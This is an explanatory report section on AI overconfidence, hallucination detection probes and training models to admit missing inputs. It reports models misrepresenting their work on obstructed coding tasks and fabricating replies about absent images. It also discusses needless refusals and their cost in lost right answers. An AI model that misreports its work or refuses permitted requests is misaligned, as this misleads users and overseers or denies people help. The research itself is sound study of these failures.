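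Larger models can judge their confidence well when the lack of information is obvious. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions, including 50 that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. The best models usually gave their answers a 25% chance of being correct, which is appropriate for a blind guess among four options, though they were correct somewhat more often than that.

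Across all 200 questions, however, five of the 15 models had a worse average squared error in their confidence than random guessing with a constant reported confidence of 25%. The newest models are still overconfident on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It predicted success on 62% and succeeded on 10%. Some of that gap is a selection effect, because choosing the problems with the highest estimated chances of success tends to favor those whose chances the model overestimates.

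Kim and colleagues retested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the detectors flagged replies such as "I don't know" more often than confident errors. A benchmark that counts those replies as hallucinations can therefore give a detector a high score for flagging answers that already express uncertainty. For errors that no rewording could correct, the model's internal signals were more informative than its output.

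### Reading the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fitted weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy this way instead of from ten samples.

*Mirage Probes* tests whether a probe can detect when a model ignores a picture it was given. It ran each question with and without the picture. It labelled the reply with the picture as mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model replied that it couldn't answer when the picture was missing. It then reworded questions until the same picture produced a reply of each kind, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

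On these matched pairs, simple probes were right 57% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that only counted the words in the reply was right 45% to 67% of the time. The 81% is the best test result among many attention heads and layers, so luck probably raised it. Accuracy also varied with the type of question. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe trained on the activations passed between layers reached 72% on radiology questions alone but 61% on a mixture of three benchmarks. The paper suggests that some mirages come from an invented picture and others from the wording of the question, but its evidence for this is only correlational.

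Even 75% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If one reply in ten ignores the picture, a probe that is right 75% of the time, both on those replies and on the rest, would correctly flag 7.5 of every 100 replies and wrongly flag 22.5, so three in four of its warnings would be false.

Another type of probe, which uses the difference between the model's activations with and without the picture, did much better, with accuracies of up to 98%. But it requires running the model both ways, and a tester who has done that can simply compare the two replies, which is how the researchers assigned the labels.

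Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, examined what such detectors respond to. They had six open models caption 5,000 photographs and used seven existing methods to find invented objects. They also tried a method that used only how late in the caption an object appeared, ignoring the photograph and the model's activations. Its average AUROC was 0.797, and the best of the seven reached 0.813. Models tend to mention large, obvious objects first and to invent small ones later, so in ordinary captions an object's position is a good clue to whether it was invented.

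Some detectors relied mostly on this clue. The two attention-based detectors performed about as well for one LLaVA model when the researchers replaced the photograph with a plain grey image and kept the old caption. A detector that used the photograph would have fallen to chance, because a grey image doesn't show which objects were really there. When the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest objects first, both detectors fell close to chance even on the normal photographs.

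A detector like that can't detect a blank image. Other detectors did respond to the grey picture, including two that use only word probabilities. Combining all seven with word position raised the AUROC for LLaVA from 0.83 to 0.89. Before relying on an internal detector, a developer should at least test it with the picture blanked and with the objects in an unusual order.

Probes on text models also perform worse when the questions change. Tan and colleagues' probes detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.75–0.86 on the dataset they were trained on, but 0.69–0.79 on a different one. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations raised the AUROC on the different dataset to 0.79–0.88.

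### Instructions and training

Telling a model to abstain is easy to try, and in Setiawan's tests it worked well when the answer was missing but not against planted falsehoods. Huang and colleagues tried five ways to reduce confident errors without changing the model's weights, including cautious instructions, asking the model to correct itself, and voting over several samples. None removed more than about 8% of these errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. Visual contrastive decoding, which counts a picture's contribution twice, changes a model's answers but doesn't teach it to abstain.

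Training can have a much larger effect. Besides the exercises with deleted images and disabled tools, OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking coding tasks with obstacles such as missing network access or an impossible amount of work, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish them. gpt-5-thinking misrepresented its work in 17% of obstructed coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3, and did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

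These results compare two models that differ in many ways, so the special tasks may not be the only cause of the improvement. Kang and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" labels gives clearer evidence that the choice of training examples matters. For weak inputs, that suggests training on pictures and documents with varying amounts removed. A model trained only on fully deleted images might learn to detect a missing image but still describe a half-legible one.

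Changing how a model learns from preferences may also help. A common method widens the gap between the scores of a preferred answer and a rejected one, even when the model has no basis for either answer. Huang and colleagues capped that gap where the model was uncertain, which cut confident errors in a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 35% compared with the common method.

### What needless refusals cost

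We can compare these remedies by counting how many right answers each loses for every wrong one it prevents. With off-topic passages, Fasolino's instruction to use only the supplied text made Llama lose about five right answers for each wrong one it avoided. The change from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini lost only one right answer for about every 25 wrong ones avoided.

Whether training a model to report missing files does more good than harm also depends on how often files are missing. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests lack their image, and training cuts the share of fabricated replies to them from 87% to 9%, the rates for o3 and gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's test with missing charts. That prevents about 8 fabrications. If the training also makes the model say it can't see the image in 1% of the other 990 requests, it causes about 10 needless refusals. That tradeoff may be worthwhile in a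 clinic, where a patient can upload a picture again but may act on a false diagnosis, but it may not be in an app that names garden plants. Developers can adjust the tradeoff through the penalty for wrong answers during training, but checking whether the file arrived avoids most of the needless refusals.

OpenAI's published rates don't measure how often gpt-5-thinking refuses needlessly. Its scores for missing charts, broken tools, obstructed coding tasks and AbstentionBench count only cases in which the model should have admitted a problem. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all four. A fair test would mix intact inputs with incomplete ones and report both needless refusals and failures to admit a problem.

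| Input | Checks likely to catch it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | File and error checks; input-removal test | Semantic entropy, if the model repeats one invention |
| Blank or scrambled | Compression check; input-removal test | A check that only confirms arrival; detectors that rely on word position |
| Off-topic | Matching names or record numbers; sufficiency label for text | File checks; input-removal test, if the model answers from the wrong input |
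| Insufficient | Sufficiency label; semantic entropy, if the guesses vary | File checks; input-removal test, if the input shapes the guess |
| About something never learned | Semantic entropy; stated confidence in the best-calibrated models | File checks; input-removal test, since there is nothing to remove |
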